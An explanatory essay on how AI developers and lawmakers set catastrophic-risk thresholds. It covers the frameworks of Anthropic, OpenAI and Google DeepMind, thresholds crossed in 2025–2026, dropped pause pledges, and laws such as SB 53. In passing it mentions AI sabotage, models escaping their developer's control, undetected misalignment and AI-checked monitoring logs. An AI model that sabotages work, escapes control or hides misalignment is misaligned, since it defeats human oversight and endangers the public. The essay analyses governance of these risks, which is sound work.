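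| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Gives people with low to medium resources help that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Substantially speeds up AI progress compared with the past |

Anthropic has a separate threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons that could cause harm at least comparable to that of Covid-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of specialists it would otherwise need to recruit from the few hundred best in the world. Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely through sabotage.

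Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" ratings in April 2025 and kept only "High" and "Critical". The table shows the High threshold for biology and the Critical threshold for AI research.

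These definitions are imprecise. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, objects that OpenAI's biology threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among the science and engineering graduates in Righetti's model, that could be 2,000 capable people or 20 million. Google DeepMind refers to "severe harm" without defining it. According to Stelling and colleagues, the company also described its thresholds for AI with goals of its own as exploratory and didn't tie them to any level of acceptable risk.

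The AI research thresholds are more precise. In Anthropic's example, a normal year of progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, so a year at double speed would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase. Doubling each researcher's productivity wouldn't meet Anthropic's threshold unless AI itself improved twice as fast. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* gives METR's estimate of the company's speed-up as 1.9 times. That is just below Anthropic's threshold and well below OpenAI's fivefold threshold, although the two companies measure from different baselines.

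### Thresholds crossed or not ruled out

Anthropic was the first of the three to act on a biology threshold. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with its "ASL-3" protections, which include filters for dangerous questions and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it hadn't shown that it had. In June, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected its coming models to reach its High threshold in biology, and in July, as a precaution, OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as High. Google DeepMind said in August that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level.

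Tests have improved, but TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks the available biology tests can neither rule out a high risk nor prove one. The trial arithmetic above suggests that such inconclusive results will be common, because the effects that matter may be far smaller than a practical experiment can measure.

It became similarly uncertain whether models had crossed the AI research threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early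 warning.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that one day earlier the company had reported in a system card that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. Both statements can be true because the threshold covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has seen, and the filing was based on future models and the company's overall pace.

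Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause. It plans to look for much stronger security against the best-equipped attackers, log all its critical AI development work and have AI check the logs, and test its models' behaviour more thoroughly. It must also get an outside review of any risk report that covers such models and leaves out important information. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish promising new security and safety measures and a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

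OpenAI faced a similar decision over cybersecurity. It had rated earlier models High, but in August 2026 it had preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says this evidence and the Hugging Face attack made OpenAI's work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent. In a separate notice, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities.

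Stelling and colleagues had credited OpenAI with committing to "halt further development" at the Critical level, but OpenAI released Astra later in the year. Whether that commitment required a halt depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold and whether the new safeguards were good enough, and outsiders can't easily judge either.

### How the promises changed

In its first policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a rival had already released a comparable or better one.

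Anthropic's reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it paused alone, it argued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the industry should do. It still promises that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained.

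In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accepts that it was better for Anthropic to announce that it was dropping its promise to pause than to break the promise quietly. But he argues that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it will make future agreements between companies and with governments harder. The timing supports his concern, because Anthropic dropped the promise only eight and a half months before it met its AI research threshold in November. A promise doesn't give the public much assurance if the company can rewrite it shortly before having to act on it.

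Companies also revise their thresholds. Anthropic clarified its AI research threshold in April 2026 and changed its threshold for new biological weapons in May. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updates to both. Some changes are improvements. For example, the old research threshold could have been read as referring to researchers' productivity. Anthropic publishes a record of its changes, so outsiders can check whether it has relaxed a standard. Stelling and colleagues found that some other companies had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why.

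### What the laws require

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety policy and follow it. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

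The 50-person figure is far below any definition of a global catastrophe. Sotala's threshold, for example, is ten million deaths, which is 200,000 times as high. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own policy, though it isn't clear what counts as a violation. A company can therefore reduce its chance of a fine by promising less in its policy.

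New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That version banned releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm, but did not set a numerical limit on the risk. By the time the governor signed the act in December, lawmakers had agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely.

Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, companies must set criteria for accepting a risk and leave a safety margin, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). The margin has to allow for models that improve after testing, tests that underestimate a model, and users who get around the safeguards. Companies must also give their reasons for releasing a model. They choose their own criteria, and they may estimate a risk as a probability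 or simply call it "moderate".

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

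| Policy or law | Severity | Acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None given |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from misuse | None given |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | None given |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Not "unreasonable" |
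| EU Code of Practice | Companies decide | Companies decide |

The figures for OpenAI and xAI come from the policies that Stelling and colleagues assessed. None of these policies or laws sets a numerical limit on probability, and the deadlines reported for the White House accord don't include one either. This makes them hard to compare with the nuclear and aviation limits. An AI regulator applying SB 53 or the EU code can't object that an accident is ten times too likely, as a nuclear regulator can.

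### When rivals are the baseline

Many developers measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, but they disagree about the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found companies comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a rival's model. European transport regulators do something similar when they require a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one. That works when the existing system changes little, but in AI the baseline rises with every release.

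Suppose a regulator lets each new model add up to 1,200 expected deaths a year compared with the best model already available. If twelve releases in a row each add 1,000, every one passes, but together they add 12,000, ten times the limit for a single model. Ziosi and colleagues compare this to a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. The regulator could avoid the problem by comparing every model with the risk level in the same baseline year.

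Some thresholds already use a fixed baseline. OpenAI's biology threshold compares a model with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons compares it with the best AI of 2023. But OpenAI also tracks a risk only if it is "net new", and when Stelling and colleagues assessed the two companies' policies, both allowed the company to consider rivals' practices when choosing safeguards. A company can therefore find a model dangerous against a fixed baseline but use a moving one, such as rivals' practices, to justify not protecting it fully.

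The marginal argument is sometimes correct. If an attacker can already get all the help they need from one company's model, a second model with the same ability may add almost no risk. But suppose two companies release equally dangerous models at about the same time, and either model alone would add 12,000 deaths a year. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would save hardly anyone. Preventing the deaths would require both companies to withdraw their models, and neither would see much reason to do so if it considered only its own model's marginal effect.

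Koessler and colleagues warn that it would be even worse to count models that rivals are expected to release. Every company could then justify being reckless by predicting that the others would be reckless too. They also recommend stating the added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% increase in a large risk can mean far more deaths than a doubling of a tiny one.

Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem by making a rising total risk easier to see, but it doesn't limit the total. If the company thinks the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk and goes ahead on the grounds that its own models add little, it must say how its models compare with rivals', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic has also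 promised to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk rivals have already created.

### Who should set the limit

Governments set the limits in aviation and nuclear power. Koessler and colleagues think regulators also have the most legitimacy to set them for AI, since the public bears the risk. Touzet and colleagues describe a system in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit those risk models, and regulators compare the results with a risk tolerance that society has set in advance.

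Developers reply that the science is too weak for precise numbers. Anthropic says AI is changing too fast for it to specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough. It prefers to require a strong argument for safety, and admits that people will disagree about what counts as one. It says outside bodies should ultimately decide whether such arguments are adequate.

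The company's chief executive proposed principles for AI legislation in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices change the odds. He is right about that, but it is a reason to have a limit, because a developer that can lower the risk needs to know how far to lower it.

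The developers' reply is more convincing against an automatic rule than against publishing a number. Companies already estimate probabilities, but express them in words. In its August risk report, Anthropic calls severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to detect "very unlikely", and says that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take those phrases to mean 1% and 80%, and another 5% and 60%. The first reader would infer a 0.2% chance that such misalignment exists and its harm isn't prevented, and the second a 2% chance. Anthropic could instead give a range and explain how unsure it is, as Righetti did.

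Someone independent would also need to check a public number. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which developers chose and paid the assessors, decided what they could examine, and could sometimes block bad results. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by ruling out reviewers with a financial interest in the company. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor. Unless someone sets a level of acceptable risk, those auditors can check whether a company followed its policy but have no agreed standard for judging whether the policy is strict enough.
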